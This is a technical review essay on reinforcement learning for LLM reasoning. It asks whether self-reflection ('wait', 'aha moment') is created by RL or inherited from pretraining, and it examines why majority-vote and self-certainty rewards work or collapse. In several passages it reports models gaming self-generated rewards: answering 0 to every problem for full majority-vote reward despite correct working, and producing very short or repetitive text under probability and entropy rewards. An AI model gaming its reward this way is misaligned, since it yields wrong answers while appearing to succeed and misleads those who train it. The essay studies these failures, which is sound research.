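DeepSeek's researchers think that reinforcement learning can produce reflection by rewarding right answers. Others think that models learn it from the text in earlier training, and that reinforcement learning only changes how often and how well they use it.

### The "aha moment"

The first view comes from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in January 2025 and described again in *Nature* that September. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format, but none for checking or revising its work. The researchers also left out worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what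 the model tried.

Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the traces grew much longer. The model also began to revisit its steps. In one trace, after squaring both sides of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$ twice, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and starts again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies without being taught.

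The "aha" example is weak evidence of error correction. The equations printed before the "aha" are correct, and after it the model squares both sides of the same equation again. The published excerpt stops before the answer, so readers can't tell whether the model had made a mistake.

Guo and colleagues also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check". The total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. However, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) notes that these counts do not adjust for length, and longer traces contain more of every word. The list also includes "but", "however" and "evaluate", which are common in any mathematical text. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which made the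 traces suddenly longer and may explain part of the late surge in "wait".

DeepSeek's description of the base model somewhat supports the second view. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this exposed the model to many reasoning traces. Some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek did not add such text deliberately. In their account, this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then finds and strengthens the good ones.

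DeepSeek-R1, the more readable successor to R1-Zero, is even weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can create. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of conversational, first-person traces that human annotators had helped to write. Guo and colleagues warn that its vivid reasoning style mostly reflects these design choices.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Zero's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's prompt template. Some of its answers already contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". Yeo and colleagues had reported similar findings for base models in smaller replications of R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The presence of these words in the base model's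 answers is compatible with DeepSeek's finding that "wait" was almost absent early in training, because a word can be rare in a base model and still appear often enough for GRPO to reinforce it.

A base model may copy reflective phrases without being able to correct anything. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) therefore tested self-correction itself in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*. They gave problems, along with flawed reasoning about them, to 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning was written by a stronger model in some tests and taken from the tested model's own earlier wrong answers in others. Self-correction emerged during pretraining, long before any reinforcement learning. But these tests put a mistake directly in front of the model, so they don't show how often it would check for mistakes on its own.

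OLMo-2 also shows that the ability does not depend on the word "wait". Kou and colleagues found that the 7B base model writes it only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and that the models fine-tuned from it almost never do.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) investigates why reinforcement learning helps some base models much more than others. The researchers looked for four habits: verifying a step, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. On the number game Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B already had these habits and improved far more than Llama-3.2-3B, which mostly lacked them. The researchers then "primed" Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on examples of the habits. Under the same reinforcement learning, the primed model did as well as Qwen or better. Priming with examples that showed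 the habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as priming with examples that reached correct answers.

Priming experiments change a model's habits before reinforcement learning and keep the reinforcement learning the same, so they are better evidence of cause than comparisons between finished models. They suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate if it already tends to check its work, but may make little progress if the model rarely checks. Studies of hidden states also support the view that reinforcement learning inherits reflection, since one base model already contains a direction that a reasoning model uses for backtracking.

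### Whether training expands what a model can solve

A related dispute is about whether reinforcement learning gives a model any new abilities at all. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Training raises this to 90% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 64 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

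In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at a problem, but worse when given many. This held across several model families, training algorithms and types of problem. The base models could already produce the reasoning paths that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

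For self-correction, this limit may matter less than it seems. A base model that repairs a mistake once in 200 attempts already has the ability by this standard, but a user would see a large difference if training made it do so every time. A high pass@k can also come from luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at each problem would include the right answer about 64% of the time.

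Others dispute the limit. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter base model. During training, pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening.

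The early rise is evidence against a fixed limit, but it can't show that the new solutions were absent from the base model. If the base model solved a problem once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts would miss the solution about 99% of the time. Tang and colleagues describe the discovery phase as unlocking dormant abilities, and write that pretraining sets a "rigid upper bound". *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) also found in controlled experiments that what reinforcement learning can extend depends on what the model saw earlier.

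### Where "wait" comes from

It is hard to tell when a behaviour first appears in training, because a model can do it rarely or in unfamiliar words. Kou and colleagues instead traced one word, "wait", through the training histories of open models. They had the models solve MATH-500 problems and measured how often the word appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They treated the word as absent if the rate was below 0.05, or one occurrence in 20,000 tokens.

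Their main result covers 18 zero-RL runs, starting from nine base models that lacked the word. These came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below the threshold. The table compares some of these runs with other kinds of training:

| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
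|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuning on traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, RL-Zero | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
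| MiMo-7B, RL-Zero | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero and R1-Distill both started from Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning made Open-Reasoner-Zero much more accurate without teaching it to use "wait", while R1-Distill learned the word from DeepSeek-R1's traces. When developers fine-tuned base models that did not use "wait" on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 adopted the word. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, uses "but" and "perhaps" instead.

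The accuracy gains in the zero-RL runs partly reflect the choice of prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored between 10.8% and 50.4% depending on the template, so some of the 42.9-point gain may come from better formatting. The result for "wait" is more reliable. Kou and colleagues left out runs in which they could not come close to the published accuracy, a rule they added after seeing the first failures. When those runs are included, the word stayed absent in 22 of 23 runs.

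The one exception is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, whose base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Training made the word more than a hundred times as common, and most of the new uses opened genuine self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same training recipe left a 14B model just below the threshold, and the 4B model reached a rate of only 0.03 under a different recipe. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the 4B base model, whose pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. GRPO samples so much text that even a word this rare would appear many times during training and could be reinforced.

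It is easier to tell when OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, began using "wait" often, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The word appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout pretraining. That rate jumped to 4.03 in mid-training, a shorter stage on more selective data, which in this case included reasoning traces. Accuracy rose from almost nothing to 35.7% in the same stage. The comparison shows the stage in which the change happened but doesn't show which documents caused it.

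The word "wait" isn't always a sign of reflection. Human annotators examined 27 uses of it from mid-training and judged only 15 to be reflective. A model can also reconsider a step without using the word. In Kou and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math, phrases such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace "wait", but of the sentences that began with a listed marker, almost all began with "however". Some of those sentences may well have introduced corrections.

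### What reinforcement learning does to the word

Once a model uses "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it does so depends on the training recipe. During OLMo-3's RL-Zero training, the word's frequency rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17, then fell to about 12. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B also came to use the word more. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for drifting from a reference model, the frequency fell to 0.81 times its starting value. At the same point in the released run, it had risen to 1.58 times its starting value.

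Models that used "wait" more often after training did not always make more useful checks. Kou and colleagues compared OLMo-3's solutions to one problem from before, during and at the end of RL-Zero training. The solutions were roughly the same length, but "wait" appeared 10, 16 and 36 times, respectively. The base model used it to question results, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also used it to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

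In another experiment, they tried to teach Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the habit by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions that included sentences beginning with "Wait." The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in more than three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Length could explain this, because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward, so training favoured shorter answers. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and "Wait," again almost disappeared, even among answers that finished within the limit. As a further control, they repeated the original experiment with "Next," in place of "Wait,", and about 12% of it remained after training.

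These results affect how to interpret revision markers such as "wait" after GRPO, which credits every token in a right answer equally. In the planted version, "wait" only opened sentences in solutions that were already correct, and training removed it. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning preserves every reflective phrase a model already uses, though the OLMo-3 results show that it can also make one far more frequent than is useful.

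### A better alarm that fires more readily

Kou and colleagues tested whether the model writes "wait" in response to errors. They made two copies of the beginning of a solution, one with only correct steps and one with an arithmetic error inserted. The model continued both, and the researchers recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. A "wait" after the error counts as a hit, and one after the correct steps counts as a false alarm.

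| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL-Zero | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | +0.46 |
| After RL-Zero | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | +0.01 |

Before training, the bell-curve positions of the two rates are −0.073 and −0.845, which gives

$$d' = -0.073-(-0.845) \approx 0.77, \qquad c = -\tfrac12(-0.073-0.845) \approx 0.46$$

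After training, the positions are about 0.63 and −0.66. They are further apart, so the word separates errors from correct steps better. Their average is also higher, so the model writes the word more readily for both errors and correct steps.

A lower threshold for saying "wait" explains only a small part of the increase in hits. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.77 while false alarms rose to 25.4%, "wait" would have followed about 54% of the errors, but it followed 73.7%. So about 7 points of the 26.6-point increase come from the lower threshold, and the other 19 or so from better detection.

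This makes the simplest version of the surface view hard to defend, at least for this model. If reinforcement learning had only taught OLMo-3 to write "wait" more often, $d'$ would not have risen. Before the main experiment, Kou and colleagues had registered a prediction that the word would lose its connection to errors. On their registered measure, which counted any revision marker, sensitivity also rose, from a $d'$ of 0.57 to 1.09.

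A model can get better at detecting errors and still say "wait" mostly after correct steps. Suppose one step in ten contains an error. At the rates in the table, about 21% of the "waits" before training would follow an error, compared with 24% after training. This is one reason most visible reflection can be confirmatory even in a model that detects errors fairly well.

The improvement may be specific to the training recipe. OLMo-3 Think was trained on reasoning traces and preference data before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its sensitivity for any revision marker rose only from 0.82 to 1.02 at 7B and fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86, at 32B. Each series is a single training run, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ.

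The test measures whether the model reacts to an inserted arithmetic error, not whether it corrects the error. Inserted errors may also be easier to notice than mistakes that follow from the model's own misunderstanding. OLMo-3 shows detection, one of the three tests for reflective thinking, but it is unclear whether detection leads the model to revise its work or makes it more accurate.

Kou and colleagues tried to measure that effect by inserting "Wait," after correct steps and comparing the result with "Next,". A language model acting as judge found more revisions after "Wait,", and the difference grew from 6.7 to 15.3 points during RL-Zero. But the judge detected only 27% of the revisions that people had marked. A simpler rule based on changed values showed no clear difference, but it was wrong in 45 of the 50 cases checked. The experiment therefore can't show whether writing "wait" causes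 a model to revise.

Their human labels suggest that real revisions became more common. Based on a blind audit of 60 sentences, an estimated 1.3% of sentences in the base model's traces revised something, compared with 15.9% late in RL-Zero training. Because the sample is small, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. The same judge model had shown a fall from 26.0% to 12.9% on these sentences, because it labeled sentences in the base model's text as revisions when people did not. Studies that rely on such judges could therefore get even the direction of the change wrong.

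### Self-verification at a trillion parameters

Kou and colleagues' zero-RL runs all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. Tang and colleagues, from Renmin University and Ant Group, report that a model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to learn structured formatting and self-verification, while a trillion-parameter model developed both with rewards only for correct answers and the required format.

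One published example asks for the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylindrical tank. The model calculates $320\pi/3-80\sqrt3$ cubic feet, compares this with a standard formula, and then rechecks an integral it had used. Both checks agree with the first result. This is a sensible way to verify an answer, but Tang and colleagues do not report how often such confirmatory checks catch an error.

They also do not report how often the base model verified its work before training, so it is unclear whether the larger model learned to check from scratch or started with a habit that the smaller one lacked. The second possibility would fit the priming experiment, in which reinforcement learning worked much better when the model already had some habit of checking.

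Tang and colleagues themselves trace some of the model's language to pretraining. When the model flags a possible mistake, it sometimes writes "brain fart" or swears, and it occasionally praises its own work with "nailed it". They think it picked up these phrases from internet forums.

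## When agreement with oneself leads to the truth

Majority-vote training, which rewards a model for agreeing with itself, sometimes works almost as well as training with gold labels and sometimes ruins the model. The successes are surprising because, if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, this reward should strengthen its mistakes too. The results depend partly on how voting affects a single problem and partly on what happens when hundreds of problems change the same weights.

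### How a vote locks in an answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse majority-vote training on one problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the current model. If a round of training ran until it reached the best policy for that trade-off, the new probability would be

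$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, and all other answers shrink in proportion. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, and $\beta$ is such that the odds double in each round:

| Round | Most common answer (wrong) | Right answer | All others |
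|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 91% | 4% | 4% |

A real training step covers only part of such a round. He et al. prove that $p$ still approaches 1 if the most common answer never changes and every step makes it more likely. They call this sharpening, and argue that confidence and entropy rewards have a similar effect.

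To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it was already most likely to give, whether right or wrong. Training changed the most likely answer from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

The assumption that the most common answer never changes is doubtful when two answers are close, because a vote among a few samples can go either way. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up wins. In the simplest case, where training adjusts a separate score for each answer, they find that for small steps

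$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx P\!\left(Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. If the leading answer starts one unit of noise ahead, the runner-up wins 16% of the time. With steps a quarter as large, the same lead equals two units of noise, and the runner-up wins 2% of the time.

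A right answer in second place can therefore win, but mostly through luck in the first few votes. After that, the winner is very unlikely to change. Hwang and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one letter reached 95%. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the winner didn't change for any of the 1,792 decided questions in those sets.

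### When every answer becomes 0

Lock-in on separate problems would leave a model with a mixture of right and wrong answers, but some runs end much worse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) reports that the majority-vote reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, which is called consensus collapse. In the extreme case, described in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026), the model gives the same answer to every problem.

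In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. After 846 steps, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams in a problem about a sugar solution, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about a moment of inertia, it derived the right expression, $\tau_0/k$, and again answered 0. All of its samples gave 0 as the final answer, so they all earned the full reward. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a model would earn the full majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every problem.

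The good reasoning probably survived because a sample that ended in 0 got the same reward whatever reasoning came before it. GRPO also cannot reverse the collapse, since the advantages are all zero once every sample gives the same answer.

Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting kept working as a reward only for mathematics-specialised models such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while a reward for self-certainty eventually failed in every setting they tried. The benefit of majority voting evidently depends a great deal on the model being trained. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning traces. Majority-vote training then improved the model substantially, but it did not when the fine-tuning used the same problems with only their final solutions.

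### The starting model and the number of problems

He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with all five self-generated rewards they compared. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat gold-label training on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. Careful tuning only postponed the decline. With the most stable settings they found, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

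How a model failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of all token probabilities led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Models rewarded by majority voting or self-certainty deteriorated more slowly.

Surprisingly, training was more stable with fewer problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. The sets of 32 and 128 remained stable, while those of 512 or more collapsed. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, while a large set forces a broader change. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. With 32 problems, the samples also soon agreed on nearly every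 one, which would have left almost no advantages to learn from and may be a simpler reason for the stability.

They also trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. The model soon agreed on wrong answers to all of them, yet its accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 competitions improved. In another test, the model trained on one of six problems at a time, with mostly wrong rewards. Whichever problem it trained on, it learned to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. Those two had also gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were likely to improve. Still, these results are hard to explain if wrong rewards simply train the model to give wrong answers.

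The timing of collapse varied greatly between models. Almost all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were wrong by step 200, while a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept over 80% correct rewards throughout the run. He and colleagues therefore propose the Model Collapse Step, the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote's rewards match those from gold labels, as a measure of how suitable a model is for reinforcement learning. Since a vote still correctly withholds reward from wrong answers in the minority, the match falls this low only when nearly all samples agree on wrong answers.

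Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from gold-label training, and the timing of collapse predicted these gains better than pass@k did. Running all seven to collapse took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them all with gold labels. Training a model to collapse requires no gold labels, but working out when its rewards have become wrong does, so He and colleagues are only partly right that the measure needs none.

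### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a single problem is the wrong unit of analysis, because a training step adds up the gradients, or proposed weight changes, from a batch of problems. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a given problem came from the other problems' gradients. The problem's own gradient accounted for only 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in Qwen3 models and 0.83% in a Llama model.

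A wrong label therefore has little influence on its own problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the most common answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update from majority voting still made right answers more likely on 82% of these problems.

What matters is whether the errors from different problems push the weights the same way. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

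$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The first part points in the same direction as the gold-label update. The number $s$, called shrinkage, says how much shorter it is, so shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. The second part, $E_\perp$, is at right angles to the gold update and represents misdirection. Its relative size is $R = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch have wrong labels, then

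$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of a label error and a gold gradient, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how strongly the errors and the gold gradients align across problems.

Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, each error is as large as a gold gradient, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) and there is no shrinkage, a batch of 256 problems gives an update that points 14° away from the gold one. With 2,560 problems, the angle falls to 5°. If the errors align with one another as well as the gold gradients do, the angles for these two batch sizes are 24° and 22°, and no batch size brings the angle below about 22°. A larger batch helps less in this case because errors in a shared direction add up as fast as the useful signal, rather than with the square root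 of the batch size as unrelated errors do.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on problems where the most common answer was right, and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The vote's errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about what random rewards produce.

Wilson and colleagues then compared whole updates using the cosine between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Even two gold-label updates from different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because each problem contributes its own noise. They removed this noise by dividing the cosine between a vote update and a gold update by the geometric mean of two other cosines, one between two vote updates and one between two gold updates. The result was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models, so vote updates and gold updates point in the same direction on average.

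The clearest test of the theory changed the gold labels on purpose. If a coin flip reverses each reward with probability $\varepsilon$, a reward $r$ becomes $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)r$ on average. The constant $\varepsilon$ cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves the gold update multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. Flipping 30% of rewards at random should thus shorten the update to 40% of its length without turning it. Wilson and colleagues compared this with flipping the same share of rewards by a rule, which punished the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones:

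| Reward (Qwen3-1.7B-Base) | Rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Self-certainty vote | 23% | 0.98 |
| Intuitor (confidence) | – | 0.90 |

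The corrected value can exceed 1 through sampling error, and the 1.04 is an especially noisy estimate, but the contrast at a 20% error rate is still large. It helps explain why confidence rewards are more fragile than votes. Rewarding confidence pushes the model in a similar direction on every problem, while a wrong vote favours a common mistake on one problem.

These results help explain the gain from training on the 32 problems with wrong votes. The training could improve general habits, such as how the model lays out a solution, while the wrong answers had little in common. But errors are less likely to cancel out in such a small set, so Wilson and colleagues' theory does not fully explain the gain.

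### Why gold labels still end ahead

The agreement between majority-vote and gold-label rewards holds for single updates, but small differences can build up over many. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward, using the same problems in the same order. Accuracy on the training problems was nearly identical for the first 15 steps. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after vote training and to 84.5% after gold-label training. The gains in single-answer accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points for vote training and 26.2 for gold-label training.

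Vote training did more than sharpen existing preferences. At the start, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce. Only about three problems went from right to wrong. The model hadn't trained on any of these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems, which the single-problem theory doesn't allow for.

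Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap with gold labels, so noise within a batch is unlikely to be the cause. The gap may instead come from problems on which every sample was wrong. Wilson and colleagues excluded these when comparing updates, but a vote can still reward an answer there. Those rewards affect training but not the measured cosine, and they could well push the model in a shared direction, such as toward simple default answers.

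Longer runs by Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, also favour gold labels. They trained three models for two passes over about 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Majority vote | Gold labels | Share of the gold-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3% | 27.8% | 31.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0% | 46.4% | 47.8% | 82% |
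| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 62% |

The Llama result fits what Rahman and colleagues found. It also shows the limits of the gradient measurements. The corrected cosine for this same model was 0.997 at the start of training, but an almost perfect direction at the first step is only weak evidence of where a run will end.

### Whether training makes errors shared

The optimistic and pessimistic findings come from different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, covering 5,120 problems, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about four passes through 17,000 problems. Scattered errors could cancel out at first, then become more alike because every update changes the same weights.

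Wilson and colleagues' data show early signs of this. They compared the vote's errors at different steps between step 3 and step 11. The average cosine between these errors was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for the gold gradients. The errors had a small component in common, so they accumulated slightly faster than a random walk, though much more slowly than the useful signal. At the end of the run, the errors within each batch were still about as unrelated as random ones.

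Hwang and colleagues observed a stronger effect in their multiple-choice experiments. The answer that led at the start won 83% of the time when a model trained on one question at a time, but only 68% of the time when it trained on 64 questions together. Questions that settled early pushed the others toward the same letters. Before training, the researchers had measured how updating each answer's score would affect the others, and a simulation based on those measurements predicted 67%. This is good evidence that training can create a shared bias, but it doesn't show that accuracy fell, since some of the initial leaders were wrong.

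Ding explains how such a bias could take over. Consider problems with two possible answers, A and B, and let $p$ be the chance of A. With three samples per vote, the average push toward A is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Suppose A has a 60% chance on one problem and 40% on another. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in any weights that affect both problems equally. If a random change raises the chances to 65% and 45%, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. They no longer cancel, and training raises both chances further. If the model is already confident, training reverses the change instead. For example, raising 95% and 5% to 96% and 6% gives pushes of +0.035 and −0.050, which lower both chances again. In this setup, a shared bias grows only while $p$ is between about 21% and 79%.

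This also offers a reason why larger sets of problems are more dangerous. Weights that affect only one problem get a small share of the training, and that share shrinks as the number of problems grows. Weights that affect every problem learn from all of them. With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer, so a shared bias has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

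$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared weights, $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $F_0$ is the starting push and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to roughly a quarter. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a starting confidence of 62%, collapse set in at about 536 problems. That is close to the threshold that He and colleagues found, but only because of the chosen $\lambda$, so the match isn't evidence for the theory.

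Ding tested the idea on a small transformer that judges whether three digits have a larger sum than three others. In runs that collapsed, it gave the same answer to every input. A version built so that no weight could push all answers the same way never collapsed, and restoring such a weight made it collapse. Forecasts of collapse based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

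Rewarding the small transformer for keeping its answers balanced overall stopped it from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers began to follow another shared pattern unrelated to the task. Such a collapse can be harder to spot because the answers still vary.

The accounts conflict on whether to use few problems or many. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, and expect errors to accumulate when a model keeps revisiting the same ones. In He and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on 32 problems, seeing each 600 times, did not collapse, but one trained on 16,384 problems, seeing each about once, did. Varied problems probably help errors cancel within a step but allow more total drift over a long run. Settling this would require tracking how well the errors align throughout a run that collapses.

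The most plausible view for now is that majority voting works as long as the model's mistakes are specific to individual problems, and fails once the model starts making the same mistake on many of them. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, what it learns from correct votes on some problems can fix its answers to others, but a bias such as answering 0 can also spread to all of them.

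### What a tool adds to the vote

He et al. conclude that lasting improvement needs rewards from outside the model. They suggest compilers, proof checkers and puzzle rules, which don't become less reliable as the model changes, and large collections of text, where the next words serve as the correct answers. The reward in their own experiment was less external, because the model graded its own solutions to Countdown number puzzles. This worked much better than an entropy reward, presumably because checking a sum is easier than finding one. But with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it worked with only one of the two grading prompts they tried.

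Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, bring in an actual tool. A language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the result matches the solution's final answer, that solution counts as $\omega$ votes instead of one. The training label is then

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a], \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}\omega & \text{if the check succeeds}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

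where $\hat a_i$ is the answer from solution $i$. Take the earlier example in which five samples answer 12 and three answer 15, and let $\omega$ be 3. If the check succeeds for one of the 12s and all of the 15s, then 12 gets seven votes and 15 gets nine, so the label changes to 15.

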